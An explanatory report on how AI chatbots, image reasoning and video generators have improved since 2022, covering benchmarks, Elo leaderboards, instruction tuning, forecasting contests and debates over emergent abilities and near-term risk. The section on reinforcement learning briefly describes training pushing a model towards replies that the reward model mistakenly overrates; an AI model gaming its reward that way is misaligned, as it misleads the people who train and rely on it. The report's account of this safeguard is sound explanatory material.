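# How fast AI conversation, image reasoning and video generation have improved, and what the gains say about near-term risk

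## What these systems do and how their progress is measured

Since 2022, AI systems have learned to converse in ordinary language, answer exam questions about images and generate realistic video with sound. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. People outside the field can judge these abilities by typing a question or watching a clip, so arguments about what AI will do next and how dangerous it may be often start from this progress.

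A conversation might begin with a tenant asking whether a landlord can keep a deposit over a stained carpet. The model answers, the tenant adds that the stain was there on moving in, and the model's next answer must account for that. Tests of image reasoning often use university material, such as a circuit diagram from which the model has to work out the voltage across one resistor. Video generation can start from a written description alone. A user might ask for ten seconds of two podcast hosts laughing at a joke, and the model returns a video, which in many current systems includes voices that match the lip movements.

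### How the models produce text and pictures

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text in the conversation so far, including the user's messages, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while several tokens share it after "My favourite colour is". The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred rounds.

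The probabilities come from training. Developers run enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This simple process can teach the network a good deal, because predicting the text of a chemistry textbook well depends on getting the chemistry right. A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations and on human judgments of better and worse replies. An added component converts images into pieces that the model can process alongside words.

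Most image generators use diffusion, a method that turns random speckle, or noise, into a picture. During training, developers add noise to real pictures in varying amounts, and the network learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, while the written description steers the estimates. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose used DALL-E 2, an OpenAI diffusion model, to generate a photograph of a sailboat knitted out of blue yarn. He stressed that such pictures are new and not composites of existing ones.

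Each run of a diffusion model starts from different noise, so the same request gives a different result every time. The investment firm Activant Capital classifies several leading video generators as diffusion models, including Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance. It describes xAI's Grok Imagine as an exception that predicts pieces of the picture in sequence, much as a language model predicts words.

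### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, so many benchmarks include a human baseline, which is the score a specified group of people achieved on the same test under specified conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, puts different benchmarks on one chart by dividing the best model's score by the human baseline. On that scale, 105% means the model's score was 5% higher than the human baseline. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, the best model in February 2026 scored 88.2% and the best human expert scored 88.6%, which puts the model at 99.6% of the human baseline.

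Comparisons between models and people depend on who the people were and how they worked. The human figure for MMMU is the best expert's score. On LongBench v2, a test about long documents, experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, but the experts had a 15-minute limit, which most lawyers would consider too short for reviewing a long contract. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had overtaken people and found flaws in the test data and scoring that often favoured the machines. Because of these flaws, the evidence could not show that people were still ahead either.

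*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) still describes human baselines as often unavailable or inconsistently measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, how they were recruited, and how the test differed from the model's. Readers could look for the same details behind any claim of human-level performance.

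High accuracy on one test is also weak evidence of how well a model performs at a related skill. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026, a month after the MMMU result, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. When people were wrong, they were typically off by three minutes, while models were typically off by one to three hours.

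Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. The chart behind the upper figure is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of truly bad items among the fifty that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If it means that here, the rate across a whole test is probably lower. Scores can also rise without any gain in ability if test questions end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination.

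Some tests allow several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the rest would score 30% on both.

A high pass@10 is useful when answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that can be run to see if it works. It is much less useful to a patient with ten plausible diagnoses. Videos are fairly easy to check, since a person can generate ten clips, glance through them and keep the best. The clips that circulate publicly may therefore be much better than a model's typical output.

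### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level any model has reached. They use "stagnation" for scores that cluster for some other reason, perhaps at a low level that a new method could raise. Saturation also differs from human-level performance, since two models can both outperform people and still differ measurably from each other.

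One study of 60 text benchmarks measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get a number R, then computing exp(−R²). A result near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The study found saturation in 29 of the benchmarks, more often in older ones. Having experts curate the questions helped prevent saturation, but keeping the questions private made little difference.

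A benchmark's saturation grade depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, has over 12,000 questions, and in early 2026 the best model scored 91.2% and the fifth-best 88.6%. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge tests do not distort the comparison. By that rule the gap is about 0.6 standard errors and the index about 0.67, which counts as moderate saturation. With the full number of questions, the gap exceeds six standard errors and the index is practically zero. When they compared the two rules, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one benchmark in five kept the same grade. The finding that tests become saturated as they age is therefore more reliable than the exact count of 29.

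Developers tend to stop reporting scores on tests that have become too easy for their models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, once standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. It adds that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons, so a missing score does not prove that the test has become too easy. Either way, a record of progress over several years has to switch between tests. Two measures depend less on any single test. The research group Epoch AI estimates the first, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from results on many benchmarks. The second, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

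### Blind votes and Elo ratings

The helpfulness of a chat and the visual appeal of a video can't be scored for accuracy, because neither has a right answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) instead asked website visitors to chat with two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. It collected 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week. Its successor, Arena (2026), also ranks video generators. *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the rules of a rival ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

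Both turn votes into ratings with arithmetic from chess, which bears the name of its inventor, Arpad Elo. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+10^((R_B−R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes. With a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, the power is about 0.32, and A should win about 76%. With a 400-point lead, the odds are ten to one in A's favor.

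In the original version, ratings changed after each vote. The winner gained K × (1 − P) points, where P was its predicted chance of winning, and the loser lost the same number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives K = 4 for Chatbot Arena. At that value, a model with a 76% chance of winning gained about one point if it won, while its opponent would have gained about three for winning. Artificial Analysis now fits ratings to all the votes at once, so their order has no effect.

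The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 5,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Each site can therefore choose the level of its scale. Artificial Analysis does this by setting one model, Kling 3.0, at 1,000.

On 1 December 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Arena's text-to-video ranking with 1,541 points, 27 more than the runner-up. Under the rating formula, it should win 54% of votes against the runner-up and about 73% against OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, which had 1,368 points. These percentages don't measure how close the clips come to real footage, because the ranking includes no camera footage. The top model could have a good score even if all the models were bad.

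Percentages of a rating are misleading for the same reason. Arena says the best open model, MiniMax H3, has 95% of the leader's score. Under the rating formula, the leader should win about 62% of the votes between the two. Adding 9,000 points to every rating would give MiniMax H3 99% of the leader's score, even though the videos would be the same. Stanford HAI similarly restates a 49-point lead among chatbots as 3.4%.

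Ratings from different sites do not mix either. The figures below come from Arena and from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

| Video model | Arena, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,480 | 1,211 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,368 | 1,072 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,364 | 1,094 |

The same models score 269 to 296 points lower in the right-hand column. The sites use different voters, prompts and competing models, and they set their scales differently. They also rank Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 in opposite order. Sora 2 Pro leads by four points on Arena, which may be chance, but trails by 22 at Artificial Analysis, more than the margins of error there would explain. Scores from different dates on one site can also be hard to compare. Kling 3.0 had 1,093 points at Artificial Analysis in June and has 1,000 under the current rules, because the site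 changed its reference model.

Votes also reflect taste. When Arena adjusted its chatbot ratings for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers could test models privately on the site and publish only selected scores. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest score among ten near-identical variants will usually overstate that model's quality.

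Artificial Analysis screens its voters, includes comparisons with a known consensus answer to catch careless voting, and accepts a vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. These checks make the votes more careful, but a careful voter may still prefer the better-looking of two clips even if it shows water running uphill. VBench-2.0 instead scores videos on how well they adhere to reality, including physics and human bodies, partly using other AI models as judges. Veo 3 has the highest score that Stanford HAI lists for early 2026, at 66.7%.

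### Whether people can tell generated video from real footage

Asking people to tell real clips from generated ones is a more direct test of realism. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Participants judged 60% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but for clips that Veo 3 had generated from text, they were right only 43% of the time.

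That 43% is more usefully compared with how often the same people mistook real footage for AI than with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They judged 64% of the real clips correctly, so they called the other 36% AI-generated. They called 43% of the Veo clips AI-generated, only seven points more, so they had little ability to tell the two apart.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with scenes of wars, disasters and other emergencies, each generated from the first frame of a real video. Their reviewers recognised as fake 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators, 52.9% from closed-source generators and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0. How easily people spot a fake therefore depends a good deal on which model made it. For 633 of the generated clips, all five reviewers answered "real".

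In the averages reported by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" about 47% of the time over all the clips. This suggests that viewers did not lean towards suspecting AI, although the paper concludes that they did. They were more suspicious of real nature scenes, calling slightly more than half of them generated. The study is weak evidence about which method of generation is the most convincing, because each method used a different model and contributed only six clips.

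Study designers also picked the best of several candidates for each generated clip, which makes the models look better than their usual output, although a forger would do the same. Participants know that some clips may be fake, while a person scrolling through the news has had no warning, so the error rate in ordinary life could well be higher.

### The argument from visible progress

Many people move informally from these gains to a conclusion about danger. AI video looked absurd a few years ago and now passes for real, so serious harm must be closer than it seemed. Written out, the argument has four steps:

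1. The visible gain is a real gain in ability.
2. The trend will continue.
3. Abilities that could cause serious harm rise along with the visible ones.
4. Ability turns into harm before society adapts.

Contamination, hand-picked clips and tuning for a leaderboard are reasons to doubt that a particular gain is real. They can explain an inflated score, but they explain less well why viewers can hardly tell Veo clips from camera footage.

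In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that no known law limits neural networks the way physical laws limit towers. He is responding to sceptics who compare AI progress to building a tower, which can keep getting taller but will never reach the moon, because that takes a rocket. Carlini once found this comparison persuasive. The lack of a known limit leaves room for further progress but doesn't guarantee it.

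Whether dangerous abilities improve too depends on the type of harm. Direct risk is harm done with the visible ability itself, such as fraud using a generated voice or video. This risk rises almost automatically as the ability improves, because a more convincing clip makes a better forgery. Indirect risk is harm from other abilities, such as hacking or automated AI research, that people expect to follow the visible gains. That expectation needs its own evidence. A model that renders flawless waves may have little in common with one that finds security holes in banking software, and the clock-reading results show how uneven AI abilities can be.

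Stanford HAI judges that AI is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting it. That judgement covers the field as a whole, and particular defences can adapt faster. For example, a bank that calls customers back before every large transfer has already adapted to cloned voices without waiting for legislation.

A person may accept some of these steps and reject others. Someone might agree that the gains are real, will continue and will make fraud worse, but see no connection with cyberattacks. Another person might accept the connection but expect defenders to use the same abilities in time. Rejecting a step for one harm defeats the argument for that harm only. A good defence against forged video, for example, doesn't settle whether automated AI research is a risk.

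## 2022 and 2023: Chatbots arrive earlier than forecasters expected

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs, but it was hard to talk to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives two examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked the purpose of a list called C in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both replies are plausible continuations of the prompt, because online, story assignments often appear in lists and questions about code often come from quizzes. The researchers chose prompts that showed the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

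ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, rarely did this. Much of the difference came from a fairly cheap extra phase of training.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the next-token prediction described earlier, comes first and uses the most computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, sustained for a day.

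Next, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to the kinds of prompts customers send. It continued the next-token training on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The training method stayed the same, but in the new text an answer always followed a request.

Ranking answers is quicker than writing them, so the contractors also ranked between four and nine model replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked replies yield 36 pairs. From the pairs the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number r. The numbers have to predict the contractors' choices through this formula:

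P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A reply that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons, and a reply that leads by two points should win 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies to about 31,000 prompts that come with no human answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Each score includes a deduction:

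score = r − β × log(p_new/p_old)

Here p_old is the probability the model gave that reply before this step began, p_new is its probability now, and β sets the size of the deduction. A reply that has become ten times as probable loses 2.3β points. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgements, and without the deduction, training would push the assistant towards replies that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

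The contractors preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The added training took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. But scores on several standard tests of reading and translation fell, and the team recovered only part of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in.

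GPT-3 already had some of this ability. When the team added well-chosen examples before each of GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Anyone who judged GPT-3 by its answers to prompts without examples would have underrated it and overestimated how much InstructGPT improved on it.

### What GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do in conversation

ChatGPT applied the same method to dialogue. OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and rank alternative replies within chats. Chat had made up only 8.4% of the requests in InstructGPT's ranking data. The underlying GPT-3.5 models had finished training in early 2022, so the ability was already most of a year old when the public first saw it in December.

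When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to describe a hypothetical visit. ChatGPT could also answer follow-up questions, which GPT-3 could do only if the user formatted the text as a script. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT gave plausible but wrong answers, sometimes said it didn't know the answer until the user rephrased the question, and wrote too much, partly because its trainers had preferred longer answers.

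GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI wrote at the release that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and showed up on harder tasks. Its evaluators preferred GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts, which is equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points. Evaluators had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, equivalent to about 300 points, but the comparison is loose because different people judged different prompts.

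The change was larger on exams. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 44%, GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. It also reported that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that the later tuning hardly affected it. Tuning, which was much cheaper than pretraining, had made the models pleasant to talk to, and people using them for casual conversation would mostly have noticed that improvement.

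### The forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two text benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU.

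The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The forecasters had thought scores this high very unlikely on both tests. They also somewhat underestimated progress in recognising actions in video. But they were too optimistic about robustness as measured by adversarial CIFAR-10, a test in which models label small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them.

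The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 is a fairer test. They predicted 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and Minerva came within two percentage points of that three years early. By September 2024, OpenAI was reporting 94.8% for o1, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

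Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which made the misses look worse, but that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3%, even with four more years for progress.

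Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the 2023 round and scored them in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). MATH reached 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, a little above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably close on MATH but far too low on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt noted at the time that combining two published methods should give about 74%.

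*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the 2023 round as a second general underestimate, which fits Hypermind's forecast on MMLU but not Steinhardt's on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts AI researchers among those who underestimated progress, but the record is unsettled. Steinhardt based his view of their expectations for 2022 only on hallway conversations, and when researchers gave formal forecasts for the later years, he judged those forecasts better than the superforecasters'.

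### The 2022 tournament and its later scoring

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, including domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. They argued in teams about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate, and stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

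In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the first 38 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
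| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more than experts. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. For the olympiad gold, the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. A general improvement in language models would raise all four results, so the four misses are not independent evidence.

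Although the experts were more accurate on AI, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. People who work in a field may expect it to move fast, which would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on carbon capture.

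The groups also disagreed about the longer run. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for domain experts.

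The experts did better on the benchmarks, but that gives little reason to trust their figure for long-run risk more. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Its measure of accuracy included questions on energy and weapons, so there could still be a connection specific to AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

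Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pooled the AI questions from Metaculus tournaments and found no sign of bias. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, while forecasts for the hacking benchmark Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. But Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most were again too slow, with superforecasters again the furthest behind. Todd himself had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but by September the best score was 94%.

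### Researchers who changed their minds

In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. About 740 answered, a 17% response rate according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. When the team repeated the question with a larger sample in autumn 2023, the date was 2047. A shift of about 13 years is large for a single year, but because so many people didn't answer, either date could differ substantially from the view of the whole field.

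Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind drew the most attention. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That month he wrote that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

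Hinton gave several reasons in interviews that spring. Google's PaLM model had explained to him why a joke was funny, which for years he had thought machines were a long way from doing. GPT-4 also seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than ours. And identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do. The joke argument rests on a visible gain in ability, but the argument about copies doesn't, since it applied equally to the much weaker networks of 2012.

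Hinton's range starts in 2028, so it is too soon to judge that forecast. His 2016 forecast about radiologists went badly. He said that hospitals should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still hire radiologists.

In April 2023, Bengio wrote on his blog that he had signed a letter calling for a pause because progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and he pointed to systems that could pass for a person in conversation. He said he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. In July, he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now thought it could come within a few years or decades, an estimate that has not yet been proven right or wrong.

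In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Musk launched his own AI company that July, and in December Google announced Gemini, which beat GPT-4 on most tests by Google's own figures. The letter raised the prospect of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but mostly as questions, with no dates that anyone could check.

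In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no date or probability, so later events can't show whether it was right. It did show that people building the systems took the danger seriously, or at least were willing to say so in public.

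### The critics' replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that people mistake fluent language for understanding. Among humans the two usually go together. Someone who speaks smoothly about contract law has probably studied it, so listeners judge understanding by fluency. That judgment is less reliable for a language model, which learns fluency directly. The training described above strengthens his argument. Contractors reward replies that look right to them, and OpenAI acknowledged that this stage had no source of truth to check against, so the mistakes most likely to survive are those a reader would miss.

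Marcus wrote predictions about GPT-4 in December 2022, three months before its release. He correctly expected it to keep inventing facts fluently and to make foolish errors that nobody could anticipate. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Marcus also expected that other software could not reliably build on GPT-4's output, which was fair for 2023 but did not stay true. According to Todd, by April 2026 models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

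Marcus also predicted at about that time that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot. In March a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot, and his widow blamed it for his death. One family's account can't establish the cause, but Marcus had predicted only a public link, which came within three months. He also signed the pause letter. He doubted the systems' intelligence but still worried about their risks, partly because he thought their unreliability made them dangerous.

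Marcus's record on mathematics is worse. Todd recalls that Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Schmidt was among the few who had predicted AI's advances on open mathematical problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

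LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn much of what people know about the physical world, because people don't write down what everyone already knows. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves a phone lying on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions, and nearly all of its pretraining data predated his example. His broader claim is harder to judge because leading models now also train on images and sound.

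LeCun had a mathematical argument too. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is one in a thousand, a 700-token answer is correct about half the time and a 7,000-token answer less than once in a thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and often notice mistakes along the way, and writing more helps them on hard problems. In 2023 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models that generate text one token at a time. With more than a year left before that deadline, these models are still the standard design for chatbots.

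LeCun responded to the extinction statement by saying it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had a design for AI at the level of a dog. His opponents answered that safety work has to start before the design exists, because it may take longer than the design itself. The dispute depends on how much warning people would get, which no chatbot test measures.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned GPT-4's exam results days after its release. They cited a check on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces, in which GPT-4 had solved all ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. This strongly suggested that it had seen the older ones in training. They added that even if a model had not seen the questions before, its exam score would be a poor measure of how well it could do a job, since lawyers do not spend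 their days answering bar exam questions. An exam also tests people and models differently, because it samples a few skills and assumes that a candidate who has them has others too, an assumption based on experience with humans.

Later work supported them on the bar exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth and found that the comparison group included many people who were retaking the test after failing. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and lower on the essays. Contamination explains much less about newer models. The olympiad problems of July 2025 were new when AI systems reached gold level on them.

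Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the pause letter exaggerated the threat of AI propaganda, because writing a false story was already cheap and the hard part is getting people to see and believe it. In 2024 they reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and they judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. However, they were assessing their own prediction, and video generators have improved a great deal since.

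The evidence since 2023 on AI's effect on real work is mixed. Todd reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by July 2026, ahead of superforecasters' expectations. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for models that were only good at exams. The share of work tasks done with AI assistance was 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% most forecasters had expected. Effects on employment and national output were still too small to stand out in October 2026.

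## 2022 to 2025: Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually

Minerva's sudden jump on MATH in 2022 is weak evidence of how the ability grew, because nobody outside Google had seen the versions in between. But if abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger, tests of today's models are a poor guide to what the next models will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

### Abilities that small models lack

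A model's pretraining loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth and very predictable curve as developers add data, parameters and computation. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that many individual skills don't follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

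Simple arithmetic was one of their examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

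A large model's failure on a test can mislead people about what larger models will be able to do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design or the next-token training was to blame. Google's PaLM kept both and did better than guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters.

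Wei and colleagues also recognised that their evidence might be flawed, because accepting only perfect answers hides steady progress towards them. On six of the tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores still looked random. They thought the scoring could only partly explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

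### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explains most of it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, LeCun's formula for long answers applies here too, and a model with accuracy p per step gets the whole task right with probability p^10:

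| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model gets three more steps right on average, but its score barely rises above zero. When accuracy per step then rises from 80% to 95%, the model gets only one and a half more steps right, yet its score jumps from 11% to 60%. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably solve none. A graph of such scores stays flat near zero and then climbs steeply, even if accuracy per step improved steadily.

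Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance showed the familiar jump when they scored exact answers, but improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs. With many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance on exact answers.

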